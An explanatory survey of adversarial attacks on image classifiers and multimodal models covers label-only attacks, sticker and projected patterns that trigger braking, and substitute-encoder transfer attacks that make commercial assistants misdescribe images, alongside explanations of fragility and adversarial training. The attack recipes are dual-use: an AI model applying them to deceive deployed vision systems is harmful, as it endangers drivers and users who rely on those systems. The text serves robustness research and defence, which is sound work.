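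*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the direction of the gradient using only the model's predicted labels. It does this at a point on the boundary, where a small random change can tip the label either way. Changes that give the wrong label point, on average, further into the wrong region, and changes that restore the right label point out of it, so adding up the first group and subtracting the second gives an estimate of the steepest direction. The attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance to the original image, and starts again. It needed significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

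The number of queries is still large because an accurate estimate of the direction takes many random changes. Suppose the boundary is flat and the image has the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. An estimate from 100 random changes would be about 82 degrees away from the true direction, where 90 degrees would mean no information. With 1,000 changes the angle would fall to about 66 degrees, but for an ImageNet photograph it would still be about 86. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries in another way, by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. It tries both at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that one is better.

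Queries also leave a trace. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone after the first prohibited upload. An attacker with only one attempt has to rely on transfer.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above make a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on many images. The attacker collects a set of images and looks for the δ within the budget that raises their average loss. This search takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each attack only requires adding δ to an image.

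*LAMP* (2026) applies the idea to models that read several images in one conversation. Its perturbations also disturb how the model processes the unaltered images beside them. Two perturbed images worked much better than one at every budget tested, and the attack was most effective when the perturbed images came first. The researchers chose a budget of 12/255 because larger perturbations were easier to see and hardly more successful.

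### Patches, projections and road signs

An attacker in the street can stick something on an object but can't alter every pixel a camera records. A patch attack therefore limits the area of the change but can use any colours within it. The patch may be conspicuous, but people still recognise the object it is attached to.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about images. Shown a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?", the model answers "stop". With full access to the weights, the engineers ran PGD over the whole picture to raise the score for "go" relative to "stop". After 4 steps "stop" still scored higher, at 13.1 to 11.8, but after 20 steps "go" scored higher, at 13.7 to 5.6. They could also make the model answer "eject", which a developer expecting only two answers might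 not have planned for.

They then confined the changes to a white square, to imitate a sticker. The attack worked in the digital image, but they think such a patch is unlikely to survive printing because it has to be in exactly the right place. A known remedy is Expectation Over Transformation, which moves, rotates and brightens the image at random during the search. This helps the attack work under different camera angles and lighting, much as input variation helps it work on unfamiliar networks.

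If a shirt has a dog printed on it, a caption that says "a dog" may fairly describe part of the picture, so scoring a patch attack takes more than checking whether the caption names the object. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) separates captions that mention a printed motif from captions that place the attacker's chosen object in the scene. The researchers optimised a logo against an image classifier, then tested the images on open captioning models, including LLaVA and BLIP-2. These models placed the chosen object in the scene in 29.9% of captions for visible-light images and 41.1% of captions for infrared images.

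*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida) describes a physical experiment from September 2026 that needed no optimised pattern. A team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The vehicle behind judged distance with stereo vision, which finds the same point in two camera images and measures how far it has shifted between them. Many points in a repeating pattern look alike, so the system can match the wrong pair. This made part of the car seem closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and ordinary fences can trigger it. The attack causes an error in estimated distance and does not require the system to misclassify the car.

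### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes people can't see, and found no convincing case. Subtle changes often help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make them work can still use a more visible change or start from another image.

Their main example is the stop sign, which papers on defences often cite as a motive. The altered signs that Evtimov and colleagues made to fool classifiers were easy to notice, and even these took more effort than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who slightly altered a number plate to defeat a traffic camera would at best send the photograph to a human reviewer, who could read it. A reflective spray would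 make the plate unreadable to both the software and the reviewer.

The pixel limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large perturbation under any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest available, with changes that exceeded the limit but left the digit readable. Altering only the background reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, finding an error after a median of 6 queries with no other access to the model.

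An attacker may not have to alter an image. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations lower accuracy on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He thought the share of the input space a model gets wrong matters less than whether an attacker can find the errors, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM finds errors that random sampling would almost never hit, yet anyone with a substitute network can produce them on demand. Goodfellow proposed weighting clean and robust accuracy by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a model trained against perturbations made more errors on clean inputs, so it was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

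Another reply does not depend on attackers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the pixel limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score, since a computer can reuse the original labels. It is therefore a controlled test of reliability, and a failure needs explaining even if nobody would exploit it.

The reply justifies the measurement better than the claims about security. Failing under a tiny change is informative because so little else has changed, but passing is much weaker evidence, since the background attack succeeded against a defence that had done well within the limit. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the best solutions to the toy problem mostly optimised the score itself and did not carry over to other kinds of change.

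### Misdescriptions by current multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts images and text and replies in ordinary sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of categories. The best commercial models also have hidden weights. Attackers have still managed to exploit these models through the vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for the language model to process. Open encoders are freely available, including CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions.

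The attacker takes a source photograph x, say of a panda, and a target photograph xₜ, say of a dog. With M open encoders E₁ to E_M as substitutes, they look for the perturbation that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(xₜ)),  with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε,

where sim measures how alike two encodings are. The picture still looks like a panda, but the encoders represent it much as they would the dog. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes this very pair. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described the panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

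For larger tests, researchers ask the model to describe both the perturbed image and the target photograph. A second language model then rates the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 usually counts as a success. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in August 2026, with 1,000 image pairs each. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones. Their attack starts from a perturbation produced by a trained generator instead of a random one, then refines it in the usual way. Both groups used a perturbation budget of 16/255.

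| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% |

The lower rates for the newer models don't show that they are more robust, because the attacks, photographs and judges also differed. The photographs alone make a large difference. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol dropped to 17.3% with photographs from another collection, ObjectNet.

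Chance agreement between descriptions explains almost none of these successes. Jia and colleagues ran two weaker attacks under the same criterion on six slightly older commercial models, and both averaged below 1%. The cut-off of 0.5 has a larger effect on the success rates. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a cut-off of 0.9, which requires nearly the same description, and there the success rates were between 3.3% and 12.1% on six models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. A success at the usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore means that the description includes the target's main subject, but the details often differ.

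Attack success also depends on the perturbation budget. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Their attack succeeded 81.4% of the time at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. On six open models, the success rate of the attack by Shahgir and colleagues fell from 69.0% at 16/255 to 25.4% at 8/255. Larger perturbations are also easier to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were altered picked out 42% of the perturbed ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They judged only whether an image was altered, not what it showed.

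The errors also occur when models answer questions about images. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the perturbed versions. A language model that reasons from a misleading encoding cannot re-examine the image, and giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 described the target in 64% of cases when it answered directly and in 70% with high reasoning effort.

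Some small open models are much easier to fool than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), Granite-Vision-3.2-2B called a military tank an ambulance after a perturbation of about 13/255. Phi-3.5-Vision gave the attacker's chosen answer only about 2% of the time at every budget, and the researchers say its design is worth studying.

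## Why small perturbations change the decision

Researchers have not agreed on why such small perturbations change a network's decision. Their explanations involve the shape of the function that the network computes, the number of dimensions in an image, the patterns in the training photographs, or the way the network stores what it has learned. More than one may be right.

### Local linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed these errors to linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. Their theory predicts that errors fill broad regions near an image, because any perturbation that aligns well enough with the gradient should succeed. Szegedy and colleagues had instead thought that adversarial images occupied isolated pockets.

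Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the adversarial regions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that crossed the decision boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. They also tried random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is evidence that these regions are not isolated pockets. For an ordinary network, they could use at least 40% of the mixtures. The rest left the valid range of pixel values before reaching the boundary.

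The same measurements are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the linearity theory, in which linearity alone makes networks vulnerable. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, made the boundaries flatter and moved them further from the images. If the simple version were true, flatter boundaries should not go with greater robustness. Salvatore and colleagues add that PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, so the loss must curve noticeably within the perturbation budget.

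A linear classifier can also be very robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a task from images that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 flipped the trained network's answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so it lost its robustness by bending its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

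Linearity also leaves open why training produces such steep slopes in directions that people ignore.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorems show that adversarial images can arise from the number of dimensions alone. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) considers the task of telling apart points from two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, assuming that the points are spread evenly over each sphere. In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small set of errors is close to almost every point. If a classifier gets 1% of the surface wrong on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is at most about 0.04 from an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Reducing the errors to one millionth of the surface raises this limit only to about 0.09.

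Later theorems replaced the assumption that images are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of photographs. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues treat images as points in a cube and assume that no class has its images packed too densely into a small part of it. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assume that a smooth generator turns random numbers into images, so that similar numbers give similar images. A small change to the numbers is then enough to reach another class.

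Neither argument depends on how the classifier works, so each should apply to human vision as well. If people do resist these perturbations, either natural images violate the theorems' assumptions or the distances in the theorems are larger than the usual perturbation budgets. The number of pixels also can't explain why robust accuracy differs so much between networks tested on the same CIFAR-10 images.

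Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, make assumptions about the network instead of the images. They consider convolutional networks with two classes and random weights. For a fixed input with d values, they prove that one gradient step changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. When most of the input values are well away from zero, the step has a length of the order of

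‖x‖₂ / √d.

This expression equals 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image whose values are all 0.5. That is the same as the usual L2 budget, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified.

A simplified version of the proof moves the image continuously against the gradient of the network's output. It uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output for the original image is at most a in absolute value. The gradient at that image has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length remains at least 2C/3. Moving against the gradient over that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative.

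The third fact is a form of local linearity, which here follows from the random weights. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, little widening from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition rules out ReLU, the most common activation, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to it. The larger restriction is that the theorem covers only untrained networks. It shows that fragility can arise without bad training data, but it does not show how much training increases or reduces that fragility.

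### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the photographs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

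useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0,

robust: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose cat pictures contained a faint texture with an amplitude of 2/255 and dog pictures contained its reverse. The texture would help a classifier tell cats from dogs, but it would be a non-robust feature because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 could replace either texture with the other.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to people:

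1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image and perturb the image until the network gives that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

One version of the training set used wrong labels chosen at random. The other always replaced a class with the same wrong one, so that every cat might be labelled "deer". A person who learned from the second set would call cats deer and get every test image wrong. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

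| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that also applies to ordinary photographs.

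The theory also offers an explanation for transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the images with fixed wrong labels. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial images from the original network.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a possible flaw in the version with random labels. A robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labelling removes the feature's original link with the label, but each perturbation then pushes the feature slightly towards the assigned class, and a new network could learn from that small shift. Goh found that such shifts could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. In *Discussion and Author Responses*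 (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with fixed labels guards against this. A shift of 0.1 leaves the feature at 0.9 or more for a cat that now has the label "dog", so a network that relied on it would learn the wrong rule.

Eric Wallace also objected that the second network might simply be copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be recovering the first one's weights. If it copies the first one's features instead, they said, that agrees with their theory, because only features that predict real labels would help on the test set.

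Nakkiran produced adversarial images that teach a new network nothing useful. The attack lowers one network's loss for the wrong label while lowering the loss of ten similar networks for the correct label, so it searches for a weakness that the other ten do not share. The next table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns describe a new network trained on images in which each class had a fixed wrong label. They show how often the network gives an unaltered test image its correct label, and how often it gives the wrong label used for that class in training.

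| Attack | Fools its target | Transfers to a new network | Correct label after training | Training's wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

These images fool their target network almost every time, but they rarely transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns to label cats as deer. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They had claimed that many adversarial images come from useful features, not that all do, and that repairing a network's individual faults would therefore not be enough. They also took the lack of transfer as support for their explanation of why other adversarial images transfer. However, the table limits their finding that their networks followed non-robust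 features more than robust ones. In the L-infinity test with ordinary PGD, the opposite happened, with 23.7% for non-robust features and 40.4% for robust ones.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by showing adversarial images to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They counted an image as a "bug" of the attacked network if the perturbation hardly changed the four networks' outputs. Under their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the budget that RobustBench uses, nearly all successful attacks on an undefended network exploit something that similar networks share. For an adversarially trained network, bugs still made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255.

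Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made a set of non-transferring images using Nakkiran's method, then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. The attacked network went back to the original label for 85.7% of them, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD images.

A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A new network trained normally on these images became fairly robust, which suggested that the data determine whether a network is robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken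 a similar gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues found instead that most successful attacks on the new network exploited non-robust features, which it had learned again from the rebuilt images. They argue that the features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data.

### Features that share directions inside a network

A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features, provided that most features are absent from most images. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of the units' activations, but more than 20 directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. This arrangement is known as superposition. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

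aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The reading for a feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. This interference is usually small because few of the other features are active, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for j, even though feature j itself has not changed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and became easier to attack, except for a temporary dip in vulnerability as features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

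Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so the evidence from such networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, on several versions of ResNet18. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

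In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task in which they could calculate the true class of every perturbed input. When their network had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input. When it had fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations pointed almost exactly in the direction the interference formula predicted. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on the training data. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data allowed networks trained from different starting points to arrange their feature directions differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

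Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs and narrowed the layer before the last one. For each attack, they used the last layer's weights to predict how the perturbation would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had 10. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, so interference between the classes in that layer cannot be the whole cause. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial images but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main cause, but testing this would require an experiment on full-sized networks that nobody can run yet.

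### Perceptual manifolds

Most of these theories look at what happens near a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues consider every possible image that a network confidently puts in a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

D is the number of values in an image. To draw a sample, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of c, clip the values to the valid range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this from new noise, up to a million times.

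The participation ratio then estimates how many directions the samples spread out in. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along D perpendicular directions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they have variances of 10, 1 and 1 in three directions, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

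The ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap is larger on ImageNet, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similarly high values for the caption "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters.

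Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every image, including photographs of other classes. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each of these directions adds 1/6. With D = 3,072 the term is about 510 for d = 10, and only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions if it is too small to reach the point. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about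 50 for full-dimensional ones.

If the argument is right, robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench's list of defended models, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. It was about 250 for the most robust networks, still some 25 times the value for photographs. Also as predicted, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the manifolds with the lowest ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking. A set of ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

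### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

A correlation across 18 networks cannot show whether a lower-dimensional perceptual manifold causes robustness or results from it. Robust networks usually get their robustness from adversarial training, which pushes the regions of other classes away from each training image. This could shrink the perceptual manifold as a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues note that nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds, which makes the correlation more interesting but leaves this possibility open. A direct test would be to lower the dimension through another kind of training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

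Part of the second result also follows from the sampling method. Pure noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep that high ratio, whereas larger changes can make the samples more alike. Distance and dimension come from the same searches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. The link with robust accuracy does not have this problem, because RobustBench measured accuracy separately with AutoAttack.

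A network's probabilities change continuously, so if one image is above the 0.9 threshold, every image close enough to it is too. Any set of such images therefore contains small regions that extend in all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and a difference in spread does not by itself imply the exponential difference in volume that Salvatore and colleagues infer. The ellipsoid also does not explain why perturbations within the usual budgets change the decision. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of only 1.7. The measured distances for undefended networks are much shorter, so something besides the number of dimensions must bring the boundary so close.

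The comparison with people uses a participation ratio of about 10, which describes the variety of photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. Nobody asked people which of all possible images they would call a cat. They would presumably also accept drawings, odd colours and noisy copies that CIFAR-10 does not contain, so the human set must be larger than the set of photographs, and its participation ratio is unknown. The human set is very unlikely to include the noise that a standard network accepts, so people and networks do differ, but comparing 3,060 with 10 does not measure that difference.

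Individual samples show the difference more directly. Samples from the standard network look like noise in every class, as do those from a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, whose participation ratios run from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently gain much robustness while some of its manifolds still spread in nearly every direction. At a robust accuracy of 60.04%, samples for dogs and horses become recognisable, with ratios of 307 and 289. At 71.07%, the recognisable classes are horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

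Salvatore and colleagues judged which samples were recognisable themselves. They started every sample from noise rather than from a photograph, so the shape of a horse or deer must come from what the network had learned. The samples' resemblance to real photographs is still limited. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary match those of real photographs barely better than chance.

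## Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks a network as it learns and adjusts its weights so that it gives the perturbed images their original labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a version using FGSM in 2014, and almost all the networks near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard rely on a later version that uses PGD. Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as ordinary training and needs many more images. It also usually makes the network worse at classifying unaltered photographs.

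### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights, written θ, that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum over δ is the attacker's problem from the earlier sections. The outer minimum over θ is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even the best attack does little damage.

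If the cross-entropy loss on an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. If the inner maximum, the highest loss within the budget around an image, is below 0.69, no permitted perturbation can cause an error. However, PGD can miss the highest loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness.

Adversarial training keeps the original label y for every perturbation δ. It therefore assumes, as the scoring does, that people would give every image within the budget its original label. If people would label some of those images differently, training teaches the network to disagree with them.

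### One training step

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Add random noise of up to 8/255 to every colour value.
3. With the weights fixed, run seven steps of PGD, moving each value by 2/255 at a time and keeping it within 8/255 of the original.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
5. With the perturbed images fixed, compute the slope of this loss for each weight and move the weights a small step downhill.
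6. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

The perturbed images soon go out of date because each update changes the network they were meant to fool. Random restarts are unnecessary during training because each image comes up many times, and its perturbation starts from new noise each time.

The fifth step ignores that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem explains why this is acceptable. Suppose the worst perturbation of an image gives a loss of 2.0 and the only alternative gives 1.5. A tiny change in the weights cannot make the alternative overtake it, so the slope of the maximum is the slope at the worst perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

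Images made against an ordinary network of the same design lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Images made against a separately trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%, and images made against the network itself lowered it to 45.8%.

The network also has to be large enough for adversarial training, because a decision boundary that keeps clear of a whole region around each image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the digits from unaltered images.

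### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a network under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that is close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the answer. According to RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%.

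Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part. In the notation of later papers, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, D measures how much the perturbation changes the network's probabilities, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, which the worst perturbation lowers to 0.6. The first term is about 0.11 and D is about 0.23. With β = 5, a common setting, the second term is about 1.13, so training mainly pushes the network to keep its probabilities steady.

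With β near zero, TRADES approaches ordinary training. A very large β favours a network that gives every image the same answer, so perturbations never change its output but it cannot classify images. The second term contains no label, so unlabelled photographs can contribute to it.

TRADES won a 2018 contest that drew about 2,000 submissions. On RobustBench, its robust accuracy is 53.08%, compared with 44.04% for the earlier method on the same type of network. The boundary error fell to 31.8%, but the natural error rose to 15.1%.

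### The extra computing

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation because each attack step takes about two-thirds as much as an ordinary training step. If one forward pass through the network, from pixels to probabilities, counts as one unit of computation, then computing slopes for the inputs of every layer takes roughly one more unit, and computing slopes for the weights takes another. An ordinary update needs all three, so it takes about 3 units. An attack step takes about 2 because it needs slopes for the pixels but not for the weights.

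Ten attack steps take 20 units of computation and the update on the perturbed image takes 3, for a total of 23, or 7.7 times an ordinary update. TRADES also needs one pass over the unaltered image to give the attack a reference, which adds 1 unit, and its update covers both versions of the image, which takes 6 units instead of 3. Its total is therefore 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary update, the figure Bartoldson and colleagues give for training with a ten-step attack.

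Training against FGSM would take only about 5 units, but it can fail completely. FGSM produces one perturbation for each image, and the network can learn to resist that one while staying vulnerable to others nearby. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for one type of network at several budgets. At 2/255, FGSM training gave a clean accuracy of 90.81% and a robust accuracy of 74.72%. At 12/255, clean accuracy was still 80.23%, but robust accuracy was 0.00%. A developer who watched only clean accuracy, or tested only with FGSM, might miss this failure.

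Adding random noise before the single step delays the failure. In CIFAR-100 tests from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this version had 22.68% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 23.78% from ten-step training. At 32/255 it too fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

Another way to save computing is to use the most compute-intensive attacks only at the end of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, first trained an ImageNet network for a long time on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step per image, then briefly on full-sized images with three steps. Shrinking the images cut the computing in the first phase by 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second phase, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

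### Why robustness takes more images

A network can need more training examples to become robust than to classify ordinary images well. To see why, suppose every image has 3,072 values. Each value averages either +1 or −1 across cat images, in a pattern the learner does not know, and the opposite across dog images. Every value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 3.7, so no single value is very informative. The learner flips the signs of the dog examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear score.

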